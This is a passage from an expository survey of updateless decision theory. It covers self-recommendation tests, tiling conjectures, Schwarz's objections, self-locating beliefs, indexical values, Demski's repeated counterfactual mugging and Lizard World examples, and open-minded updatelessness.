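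Some supporters of updateless choice build this into a definition. They call a decision theory dynamically stable if it always acts as its resolute version would, where the resolute version can commit to a policy. Sophisticated choice is not stable by this definition, but the definition doesn't explain why stability matters. Someone who thinks it rational to refuse Omega will not be troubled to learn that a resolute agent would pay. Dai's test is fairer to the updateful agent because it uses the agent's own standards to decide whether it should change.

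Even so, the result of the test may depend on what sophisticated choice includes. An agent that is certain none of its own promises or resolutions will hold can't adopt a better policy just by wishing to, and may see no point in trying. Dai's test assumes there is a pill that really would change how the agent decides, and the same agent would take that pill if someone offered it.

### Decision theories that recommend themselves

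Brian Skyrms in 1982 and Christopher Meacham in 2010 had already discussed whether a decision theory recommends itself. Pettigrew turns the idea into a general test. A theory is *self-recommending* if it permits its own use when someone applies it to the choice of a decision theory. Otherwise it is *self-undermining*, and Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. Passing the test is not enough to make a theory correct, because a theory that permits every option also passes.

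The test is meant to improve on arguments from exploitation, such as the money pump. Pettigrew's example is Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. An agent first chooses between 1 unit of utility for certain and a bet that yields 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. It then chooses between another certain unit and a bet that yields 0 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't. An agent following Maximin takes the certain unit both times, for a total of 2. Taking both bets would have given it 3 whether or not it rained.

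This looks bad for Maximin, but a rule that does poorly in one situation may make up for it in others. Judging it fairly means weighing its results across all the problems the agent might face. Weighing results under uncertainty requires a decision theory, and using a rival theory would beg the question, so Pettigrew uses each theory to evaluate itself.

In the simplest version of the test, the agent knows that it will face some problem with two options and two possible states of the world, but does not know which problem. The options are now the decision theories themselves. The value of using a theory is the utility of whatever it would pick, averaged over the problems and the states. If *r*(*d*) is the option that rule *r* picks in problem *d*, and *s* is a state, the expected value of using the rule is

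V(*r*) = Σ P(*d*) × [Σ P(*s*) × U(*r*(*d*), *s*)],

with the outer sum over problems and the inner sum over states. Ordinary expected utility theory picks the option with the highest inner sum in every problem, so no other rule can have a higher total. This simple proof assumes that facing a particular problem tells the agent nothing about the state, and that adopting a rule changes neither the problems nor the states.

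Pettigrew finds that Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which gives extra weight to bad or good outcomes according to the agent's attitude to risk, is self-undermining. In his 2023 draft, he says the same of nearly all the theories he considers for agents without exact probabilities. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek are more cautious in the later peer-reviewed paper, *Choosing How to Choose* (2025). They conclude that popular rules for such agents never straightforwardly undermine themselves, though these rules often require the agent to pick as an expected utility maximiser would. They also conclude that risk-sensitive theories undermine themselves only for some ways of being uncertain about which decisions lie ahead.

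The result concerns Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the options are independent of the states of the world, so it doesn't settle whether expected utility theory recommends its own use to an agent that expects to meet Omega. Omega's payment on heads depends on how the agent would choose on tails, so adopting a rule changes the outcomes. An agent that uses an updateful theory to compare the two theories before the toss would value using the updateful theory at $0 and using an updateless theory at $4,950.

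How serious this failure is depends on Pettigrew's reason for requiring self-recommendation. He argues that if a theory is correct, it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use it, because it always gives the right answer about what to choose. But a predictor can reward or punish someone for using a theory, regardless of the merits of the options it picks. Schwarz describes an environment in which someone gives causal agents good options and FDT agents only a bad option and a worse one. An engineer who expected this would not build an FDT agent, and an FDT agent that could change its theory in time would have reason to do so.

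The same trick would work against any decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Schwarz replies that this restriction is not neutral. Causal theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome also depends on what is in the sealed box, which the agent cannot control. The two sides would have to agree on what depends on an agent before they could agree on which theories pass.

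### The tiling conjecture

UDT appears to endorse itself almost by definition, because UDT1.1 already adopts the policy that is best under its prior. Any successor the agent built would also carry out some policy, so the agent can't expect it to do better. This reasoning assumes that the agent can finish comparing policies, that others respond only to its policy and not to the program behind it, and that the agent will not come to prefer a successor with a different prior or a better way of working out consequences.

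A *tiling theorem* would replace these assumptions with stated conditions and a proof. It would show that an agent of a certain kind, when free to rewrite itself or build a successor, chooses a new version or successor that makes decisions the same way. That agent would do the same in turn, so the pattern would repeat like tiles on a floor.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* presents a dialogue with an imagined critic, who argues that any departure from updateless choice gives the agent an incentive to become more updateless. Demski replies that he knows of no tiling theorem for UDT, so the claim that a UDT agent would choose not to modify itself is "only a conjecture". He also doubts that the conjecture holds for agents with very broad priors, because if he can see that such an agent will have trouble learning, the agent may see it too and modify itself.

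A short calculation shows that an updateful agent would want to change before meeting Omega. Demski's account has no comparable proof for the other half of the case for UDT, the claim that an updateless agent would be content to stay as it is.

### A useful disposition and a rational act

Even a tiling theorem would not persuade Schwarz, because he accepts that an agent may do well to have a certain disposition but denies that this makes the resulting act rational. His example in *On Functional Decision Theory* is a person who has committed an indiscretion and can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen to the person again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to receive the threat. Schwarz thinks anyone who has already received it would be insane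 not to pay.

The advice to refuse depends on just how good the blackmailer is. Suppose he makes a wrong prediction with probability *e*, and threatens only people who he thinks will pay. Someone who pays receives a threat with probability 1 − *e* and loses $1. Someone who refuses receives one with probability *e* and loses *R*, the cost of ruin. Refusing is the better policy on average only if

*e* × *R* < (1 − *e*) × $1.

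If ruin costs $1,000,000, an updateless agent refuses to pay the dollar only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. Against a less accurate blackmailer, it pays as well.

The best reply to Schwarz appeals to this average. A commenter on his post pointed out that if predictions are perfect, an agent that refuses never faces the threat, so the case in which it does worse can't occur. If predictions are nearly perfect, that case can occur, but much less often than refusing keeps the blackmailer away. Another reader, dxu, argued that the person deciding how to respond to the threat may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast. In that case, deciding to refuse helps ensure that the blackmailer never makes the threat.

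Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He would rather judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He also says that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. But his test starts with an agent already in the problem, so it leaves out the benefit of avoiding threats, which an average taken from before the threat includes. Each test favours the theory that evaluates choices from the same starting point, and Schwarz acknowledges that he can't prove his test is better.

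Schwarz also suggests getting the useful behaviour without a new decision theory, by changing what the agent cares about. A person with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer. For that person, refusing is rational even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave them alone. Likewise, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own has reason to stay silent. Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. His remedy does not help an agent that cares only about money and expects to meet Omega.

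One of Schwarz's cases is harder to answer by averaging. A man deciding whether to have children knows that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, which leaves him much worse off than a causal agent in his position. The commenter replied that the story leads to an infinite regress, because each father needs a father who reasoned in the same way. Schwarz answered that the link between father and son need not be certain, and that he sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The case relies on the man caring greatly about his own existence, which UDT has difficulty representing.

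### Keeping faith with one's past self

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to preserve the useful advice while granting much of Schwarz's objection. Schmied suggests that people who recommend paying Omega or refusing a blackmailer are describing loyalty to a past self rather than rational acts. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and *commitment theory* would study which irrational choices an agent should make its future self carry out.

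Everyone in the dispute agrees that it would be good to bind oneself before meeting a reliable blackmailer. Schmied proposes that an agent cover all such cases with one "great commitment", by resolving now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. An agent that has made this commitment pays the driver who rescued it from the desert, even once it is in town. It still thinks that paying is pointless, but it would feel it was betraying itself if it walked away.

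This partly fills the gap that resolute choice left in Nesov's version of the game. Schmied's agent made a general promise in advance, so it has a promise to keep even in a situation it did not foresee.

He tests the idea on a version of Will MacAskill's Bomb problem. A person alone at the end of the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box either is empty or holds a real bomb that will burn the person to death. Omega, now long dead, put the real bomb there if he predicted that the person would choose the right-hand box on seeing the real bomb. Omega errs in this situation once in a trillion trillion cases. The person sees the real bomb in the left-hand box.

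FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. Judged beforehand, a policy of going left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of going right makes having to clean up glitter almost certain. Going left is better in expectation unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Critics of FDT regard this as a decisive counterexample. In Schmied's telling, the person weeps, reaches for the right-hand box, and then takes the left, because they could not bear to break their commitment. Readers may find this tragic but understandable. It's an open question whether a real person could keep such a commitment.

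Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically good", since it covers only what it is good to have committed to. But what counts as good depends on when the agent judges it. A commenter on his post observed that the commitment would make an agent updateless only about things it learns afterwards. Becoming updateless about earlier observations as well would look like a loss, given what the agent already knows. The causal agent that rewrites itself on Monday differs from UDT in the same way. Schmied expects commitment theory to fail in the end because nobody can avoid questions about alternate realities and changing the past, and he thinks the LessWrong view is closer to the truth.

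In another comment, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran agreed that two questions had become mixed up. He thinks causal decision theory is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act. He compares this to the dispute in ethics over whether to judge single acts or general rules by their consequences. If he is right, a correct theory of rational acts may advise people to use some other theory, and Pettigrew's requirement that a theory recommend itself is too strong.

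### Causal agents that might be simulations

According to the argument for UDT, the agent refuses to pay because it updates. Cooper and colleagues study another possibility, in which the agent updates on everything it sees but refuses because it is mistaken about who it might be. They ask whether a causal agent with suitable *self-locating beliefs* (beliefs about which person or copy in the world it is) would approve of the policy that looks best beforehand.

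In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might make its forecast by running a simulation of the agent. An agent standing in front of the boxes can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulated one. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the sealed box. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. With a probability of one half for each, taking one box is better by

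0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A causal agent with these beliefs takes one box.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent being asked for money after tails. The simulated agent also sees tails, so an agent that sees tails can no longer be sure the coin landed that way. It is equally likely to be the simulation on heads or the real agent on tails, and its expected gain from paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Paying had the same expected value before the toss, even though the agent has now conditioned on everything it saw.

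Less reliable predictors raise a familiar dispute about probability. Suppose Newcomb's predictor tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates the agent, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. The heads world contains one instance of the agent and the tails world contains two. *Halfers* keep the probability of heads at one half, which gives the agent a one-in-four chance of being simulated. *Thirders* give more weight to worlds with more instances, so they put both the probability of heads and the chance of being simulated at one third. Either belief is enough to make a causal agent take one box here. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that a generalised form of thirding makes causal choice compatible with the best policy chosen in advance when decisions are linked only through exact copies of the agent.

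Cooper and colleagues extend this to other kinds of links. In their model, an agent chooses a single policy, which assigns a probability to each action. Other parts of the world, called dependants, have policies that are functions of the agent's. The dependants may be predictions, copies, or merely people who think like the agent. The model runs from state to state, with one dependant acting in each, until it reaches an outcome, which has some utility for the agent.

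One example has twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and chooses on two occasions, and a single defection counts as defecting overall. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

The formula works as if someone were simulating Dorothea, although nobody in the story does. Dorothea can imagine that Theodora simulates her three times on each occasion, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and goes against it with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated choices and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

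Exact models of this kind exist only when F is a polynomial of a suitable form. For other continuous functions, Cooper and colleagues use a series of simulation models that come increasingly close to the real problem. If F is differentiable, they can also assign self-locating beliefs directly, without assuming any simulations. In these cases, a causal agent would approve of the policies that look best beforehand. It may also approve of other policies, so the result does not show that causal reasoning always leads it to the best one.

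The method fails when F jumps, as it does if a predictor fills the box only for agents who are certain to take one box, since even a tiny chance of taking both changes the prediction. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always makes causal choice compatible with the best policy. They also assume that the dependants' actions at different times are independent given their policies, and they show that they can't drop this assumption. Even where the mathematics works, an agent has to accept that it might be part of someone else's forecast. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with anything that is certain to act as it does. Schwarz would not do so, since he is sure that he is the real version of himself.

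### Values about "me, here"

A simulated agent that cares only about itself has no reason to pay Omega, because only the real agent will receive any money. Cooper and colleagues' model avoids this difficulty by assigning utility to the outcome of the whole process, so every instance of the agent has the same aims. Most people, however, seem to have *indexical values*, which refer to "me", "here" or "now" and so are about different things when different people hold them.

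Such values are unstable even without a predictor. In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist has an equal chance of becoming either copy, so it expects half a unit from the first option and one unit from the second, and wants the chooser to pick the second. But the copy that chooses is also an egoist, and takes the one unit for itself. The original would therefore want to become a different kind of agent before the copying.

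Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first agent has a utility function that depends only on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment and tries to maximise the reward it perceives. The second starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Neither agent pays Omega, and both would want to change themselves. The third has, from its creation, a detailed and permanent description of one individual in its utility function. This agent can be stable under reflection, but people are not born with such descriptions of themselves.

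UDT allows only the last kind of selfishness. Its utility function, U(E), assigns values to the histories of worlds and does not take the agent's input as an argument. It can give double weight to the person in room 1, but not to whichever person the agent turns out to be. Dai has stressed that a UDT agent need not value all its copies equally. The weights only have to stay the same whatever the agent observes. The agent avoids the egoist's conflict because its designers have left out the values that cause it.

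UDT requires an agent to keep both its values and its prior fixed. An agent that cares about everyone equally but updates on seeing tails gives no weight to people in the heads world, so it still refuses to pay.

Kosoy thinks the updateless intuition is sound and that indexical values are no reason to give it up. She compares copies that disagree to a person who discounts the future unevenly, and so plans to start saving next year but changes their mind when next year comes. Humans may have such conflicts, but she thinks a rational agent should be able to settle them by negotiating with itself, and that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies.

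Dai is less sure what people should do if they find they have such values. An agent that only wants to satisfy its present aims would write a fixed description of itself into its utility function and remain selfish for good. A person might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and try to return to their earlier values. If they went back to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. Dai does not say which course is right. He also leaves open whether people should keep their unstable way of deciding because they value having a decision theory that isn't too alien.

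## How an updateless agent can fail to learn

An updateless agent always keeps the probabilities it started with. It can still learn from experience if its choice after an observation matters only in the worlds where it makes that observation, as in Dai's urn example. In other problems, the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent does in another, so the agent may keep acting for the sake of a branch that it knows never happened. This worry motivates Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

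### The same coin every week

The essay starts with an ordinary counterfactual mugging, in which the coin lands tails and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns with the same request, explains that it is still using the same toss, and says it will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and that its utility is linear in money, with later dollars discounted so that the infinite sums stay finite.

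Let a dollar *t* weeks from now count for *d*ᵗ of a dollar today, where *d* is slightly below one. Before the toss, a policy of paying in week *t* adds

*d*ᵗ × $4,950

to the agent's expected utility, where $4,950 is the value of a single game. This is positive in every week, so the best policy is to pay every time. If *d* is 0.99, the weights of all the weeks add up to 100, and always paying is worth $495,000 compared with nothing for never paying. The calculation does not depend on how much the agent has already paid. After a hundred weeks it has handed over $10,000 and knows that it will never get anything in return, but UDT still tells it to pay.

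Demski expects that many readers who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. Strictly speaking, the repetition adds nothing, because the agent already knew in the first week that the coin had landed tails. One reader compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another thought UDT handled it well. Demski conceded that the example conveys his intuition mainly to people who already share it. (He also offers a version that replaces the coin with a digit of pi, so that the other branch is mathematically impossible.)

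### Lizard World

His second example is more serious, because it casts doubt on whether UDT pays Omega even once. Suppose the agent's prior gave it a 50 per cent chance of being on Earth and a 50 per cent chance of being in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward any agent whose policy, including what it would have done on Earth, matches that of an updateful agent.

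Demski gives no figures, so suppose the lizards' reward is worth $20,000 and Omega's game on Earth is again worth $4,950 to an agent that pays.

| Policy on Earth after tails | Value on Earth | Value in Lizard World | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay Omega** | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

UDT now refuses to pay. Even if the agent has lived on Earth for forty years without seeing one of these lizards, it still gives Lizard World a weight of one half. An updateful agent also refuses, but only because it has seen the coin land tails. The lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, in which the agent gives up something in its own world for a reward in a world it isn't in.

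The prior doesn't have to take lizards so seriously. If Lizard World has probability *q* and the reward is *R*, UDT refuses whenever

*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × $4,950.

At a probability of one per cent, any reward above $490,050 is enough. A smaller probability requires a larger reward, but some reward will always be large enough unless there is a limit to the utility possible under a hypothesis.

People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging are therefore making an assumption about the prior, usually that the agent began with only the probabilities stated in the puzzle, one half for each side of the coin. A real agent would have begun long before it met Omega and would have had to learn that it was in such a game. Demski points out that for this agent to pay, its prior must contain no other consideration strong enough to change its choice, which he thinks is implausible. An agent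 that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior. The usual theoretical example is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, including a great many strange ones, and gives more to worlds with shorter programs.

One reader objected that updateful agents face the same difficulty. An agent that starts out convinced that God will reward it after death for never eating apples may avoid apples all its life. Demski agreed that this is a problem but thought UDT's version was worse. An updateful agent can lose confidence in the apple-hating God as evidence comes in, and a teacher can correct its estimate of apples' value. Neither remedy helps against the lizards, because UDT uses only their prior probability. Giving less weight to complicated hypotheses may not help much either, since a world of lizards who reward updateful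 behaviour everywhere can be described briefly.

Another reader suggested that the strange worlds might cancel out. If the prior also contains lizards who punish updateful behaviour, only the difference between the two groups affects the agent's choice. Demski granted that he had overstated the case but didn't expect everything to cancel. He still thought an agent with a broad prior would often be influenced more by worlds it isn't in than by what it knows about its own.

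### Two conditions for learning

Demski defines two conditions to describe what such an agent lacks. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ conditioned on the agent's first *n* observations.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every *n*, there is a time after which all of the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where *f*(*t*) is a number of past observations that never falls as time passes and grows without limit.

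Learning-UDT's condition applies to every *n*, including zero, so from some time onwards, every decision must be best according to the original prior P₀. The agent therefore follows UDT, apart from a possible period of early misbehaviour. From some later time, its decisions must also be best according to P₁, then P₂, and so on. The earlier priors still apply, so the condition can hold only if the same actions are eventually best according to the original prior and all its updated versions.

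In the repeated mugging, the best action under P₀ is never the best action under P₁. If seeing tails counts as the first observation, P₀ gives heads a probability of one half, which makes paying every week best, while P₁ gives heads a probability of zero, which makes refusing every week best. No agent can do both, so no agent that starts with this prior can satisfy Learning-UDT once the coin has landed tails. The condition could hold if the prior gave heads a probability of less than about one per cent, because refusing would then be best under P₀ too. Learning-UDT therefore limits the priors, and the links between branches, that an updateless agent can have if it is to learn.

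Eventual Learning instead changes how the agent decides. Suppose an agent that knows Omega's rules from the start always plans from the beliefs it held ten weeks earlier. For the first ten weeks of the repeated mugging, it still plans from P₀, so it hands over a total of $1,000. In the eleventh week, the beliefs it plans from include having seen tails, so it stops paying. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the same agent would pay every time it saw tails, because its ten-week-old beliefs would always give the latest coin an even chance. The agent would also learn to ignore the lizards.

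An agent with no delay, for which *f*(*t*) equals *t*, also satisfies Eventual Learning, but it is fully updateful and never pays. Demski wants slower learning, so that an agent that keeps meeting Omega with new coins eventually learns to pay. But an agent with any finite delay isn't dynamically consistent, because before the toss it would still want to bind itself to go on paying after the tenth week.

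Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, but he does not claim that rationality requires it. He leaves open whether some rich prior would let an ordinary UDT agent both learn and pay Omega. He compares the restriction on priors to a standard assumption in the theory of learning. An agent can't safely explore a world in which one wrong action might permanently ruin its prospects, so theorists often assume that the world contains no such traps. They could likewise assume that no branch has a permanent effect on what the agent should do in another. One commenter thought that perfect updatelessness and learning can't be combined, since learning means eventually planning from something like one's updated beliefs.

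### Thinking of something new

The prior can also be too narrow. Macé, Clifton and SMK asked in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what an updateless agent should do after *awareness growth*, which is when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. For example, a player might discover an important rule halfway through a board game. Conditioning can't handle this discovery in the usual way, because the player's prior gave no probability to a rule they had never thought of.

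An agent could ignore the discovery and keep to its plan, which Macé and colleagues call being *closed-minded*. This is dynamically consistent but can be disastrous if the prior left out something important. It may also be impossible, since the new rule might forbid the move the agent had planned. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under this revised prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

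The worked example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. The predictor knows how Alice will respond to each move and chooses its move accordingly. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. At first, she is aware only of predictors that want to avoid a crash. Against such a predictor, her best policy is to go straight whatever it does, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

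Then Alice sees the predictor go straight. It occurs to her for the first time that the predictor might be "crazy", meaning that it goes straight no matter what she does. If she should have given this possibility a probability *p* at the outset, her two remaining policies have the following values:

- go straight anyway: −10*p*
- swerve if the predictor goes straight: −1

She therefore swerves if *p* is above 1/10. If she thinks *p* should have been 1/2, with the two kinds of predictor equally likely, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves. If she thinks *p* should have been 1/20, going straight is worth −0.5, so she does not swerve.

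This last case shows how open-minded updatelessness differs from ordinary updating. An updateful Alice who sees the predictor going straight compares −1 with −10 and swerves, whatever her prior. The open-minded Alice adds the crazy predictor to her prior but doesn't condition on what she has seen the predictor do, so she still gives weight to worlds in which her firmness would have made a normal predictor swerve.

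The answer now depends on how she should set *p*, which Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open. She might treat the possibilities as equally likely, or ask what kinds of predictor evolution tends to produce. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the agent's old probabilities. If she thought snow was twice as likely as hail before she heard of sleet, she should still think so after learning about it. But Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who deny that this can be a general rule, because becoming aware of a new possibility can itself be relevant to how likely the old ones are.

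A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* suggested that Alice could set aside some probability from the start for things she hasn't thought of. The reply was that she should, but would still have to decide what to do once one of those things occurred to her. Philosophers disagree about how well orthodox Bayesianism, the view that beliefs should be probabilities revised by conditioning, can handle this kind of awareness growth. The common view is that it would need a catch-all hypothesis like Alice's, and that such hypotheses are defective. De Canson rejects that argument in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and holds that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth.

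Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from a theory by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, in which an agent adds new hypotheses while it learns. Ordinary conditioning guarantees that an agent's beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, but according to *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021), Wenmackers and Romeijn's theory does not. The paper also presents a version of the theory that keeps a form of the guarantee.

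It also doesn't solve Demski's two problems. An agent that has always known the coin might land either way discovers no new possibility when it lands tails, so it keeps paying Omega. An agent whose prior includes Lizard World is already aware of the lizards. Revising the prior helps only if the agent can also decide it should have weighted a familiar possibility differently. One commenter on Demski's essay said this had been part of the original idea, since an agent might revise its prior by thinking harder about how to set priors. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, LessWrong's summary of the subject, now describes the approach broadly, as letting the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

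### Must an agent trust its own prior?

The imagined critic in Demski's essay thinks it is a mistake to make an updateless agent learn. UDT departs from what looks best in the agent's present situation only when its choice there affects something elsewhere that is worth more under the prior. The critic considers this a good reason to depart, and a rule that makes the agent learn would require it to ignore such reasons. The critic also sees no acceptable way to make the agent learn. If the agent updates, it becomes dynamically inconsistent. Anyone who instead builds a prior that rules out the troublesome links between branches has to explain why reality rules them out too, or they are giving the agent false beliefs.

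Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that nothing in reality rules out the repeated mugging or Lizard World. His main reply is that a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason. UDT's advice is the best available if the prior is right. In a puzzle, the prior is right because the puzzle's author stipulates that the coin is fair, but nobody guarantees that an actual agent's prior is right.

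The critic answers that an agent's prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. If the agent evaluates possible beliefs by how well they would guide its later decisions, it will expect its own to do best. Demski points out that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can reasonably expect Bob's beliefs to be more accurate than hers if he has seen more, even though she doesn't know what they are. She can expect the same of her own future beliefs. The critic replies that Alice can condition on Bob's beliefs once she learns them, so agents don't need a special procedure for replacing the prior.

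To answer this, Demski asks the critic to imagine that people know exactly what humans value and can build a working UDT machine to pursue it, but must still choose the machine's prior. The critic wants to use humanity's own prior, because a broader one would make the machine sacrifice things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it miss bargains that people would endorse. But nobody knows exactly what humanity's prior is. Demski supposes that two candidates remain and that the machine will be able to tell which is right, though people cannot. If the machine planned from a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, it would cause what people would regard as a catastrophe. The critic agrees that the machine should find out which prior is right and then use it. Demski replies that people are also still working out which prior they endorse,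 so they too should change the one they plan from as they learn more.

The forum user cousin_it doubted that the machine would need anything beyond ordinary UDT. In his example, one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. A UDT machine can learn the answer because its policy can depend on what it finds out, so it would do the calculation and open the right envelope. If it had no time to calculate, it would leave both closed.

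In reply, Demski described a machine that can fill the universe with puppies or rainbows and assigns a prior probability of one half to each being the valuable one. A universe of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are valuable, a universe of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The machine will find out which world it is in. With ordinary hypotheses, the best policy is to act on what it learns, as cousin_it said. But Demski also considered "nosy" hypotheses. Under the nosy rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are valuable even in the world where puppies are supposed to matter. The nosy puppy hypothesis is the reverse.

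| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever matters in the world it finds itself in | 95 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, always making rainbows has a half chance of being worthless and a half chance of being worth 100 in each of the two worlds, for an expected total of 100, so the machine makes rainbows whatever it observes. Cousin_it struggled to see how such hypotheses could make sense. Demski replied that they might well be nonsense, but they are mathematically possible, and a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that an agent can remove only by learning.

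Another commenter objected that if some lizards reward agents for not updating on observations, others could reward them for never revising their view of which prior is right. An agent has no fully general way to tell in advance which changes of mind are safe. Demski was willing to exclude such cases by assumption when proving theorems, provided the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when they occurred.

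Demski's reply to the critic works better against Lizard World than against the repeated mugging. Few people who thought about it would endorse a prior that gave the lizards a 50 per cent chance, so someone who had such a prior would have a reason to change it. But almost everyone endorses giving a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads before the toss, and seeing tails is no reason to think that was wrong. Demski therefore needs something else to justify stopping the weekly payments. He suggests letting the hypotheses in the prior bargain with one another, an idea he turned into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* the following year.

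Demski's other reply to the critic was that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT. That reply is now weaker, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. Such results depend on their assumptions. A commenter on the 2024 essay had argued that a person's decision about how to program a machine may be correlated with other people's decisions, while the machine's decision a thousand years later may be correlated with those of other machines. If so, the person may not want the machine to reason from its own correlations, as UDT would. Demski thought a tiling theorem would probably have to assume that the two decisions have the same correlations.

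### Paying a proven fraud

The lizards do not have to exist to influence the agent, and a swindler can take advantage of this. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 and claims to represent a rich patron. The patron, he says, gives $1,000,000 to people who would hand over the money even to an impostor who had confessed to being one. The agent's prior gives a one per cent chance to a world with such a patron and a 99 per cent chance to a world with only an impostor. The policy of paying a confessed impostor is then worth

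0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $9,901.

The stranger now signs a confession. An updateful agent concludes that there is no patron and keeps its money, while an updateless agent still pays, even though it understands the confession.

This makes the updateless agent exploitable, but the swindler must claim that the reward depends on what the agent does after the lie is exposed. An ordinary lie wouldn't be enough, because if the patron rewarded only people who paid his genuine representatives, the agent's best policy would be to pay them and turn away confessed frauds.

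An impostor also can't raise the prior probability of the patron by talking about him. He has to find a claim that already has a high enough prior probability for the size of the promised reward, and a broad prior includes many such claims. A prior in which the probability of a reward fell faster than its size grew would protect the agent against very large promises. So would an equally likely patron who rewarded people for turning impostors away.

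UDT has a further defence, which it also uses against blackmailers. It takes into account that a policy of paying impostors attracts more of them. If the agent expected more than about 101 impostors to take $100 each in the world without a patron, the policy would cost more than it was worth, and the agent would refuse them all. But this defence works only if the agent's prior correctly predicts how many impostors will come.

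An open-minded agent could decide that it should never have given the patron a one per cent chance. But if its prior can change, other people can try to change it. In the game of Chicken, Alice thinks of crazy predictors only because she sees the predictor go straight. If she would then swerve, a normal predictor can foresee this and go straight on purpose, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define a second kind of open-minded agent that doesn't revise its policy when doing so would let someone exploit it in this way. Such an agent always goes straight, so it crashes into every crazy predictor. If *p* is 1/5, going straight has an expected value of −2 under the revised prior, while swerving is worth −1. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the first kind of agent, even though it can sometimes be exploited.

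In the comments, the person who had first described commitment races objected that agents would now race to shape one another's revised priors, by making threats or by acting crazy in ways nobody had thought of. One reply was that an Alice who had been aware of crazy predictors from the start would have swerved too, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that as well. He answered that people who give in to threats can similarly say they would have wanted to give in if they had known from the beginning that someone would threaten them, and they are still exploitable.

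## Whether to update on the results of one's own reasoning

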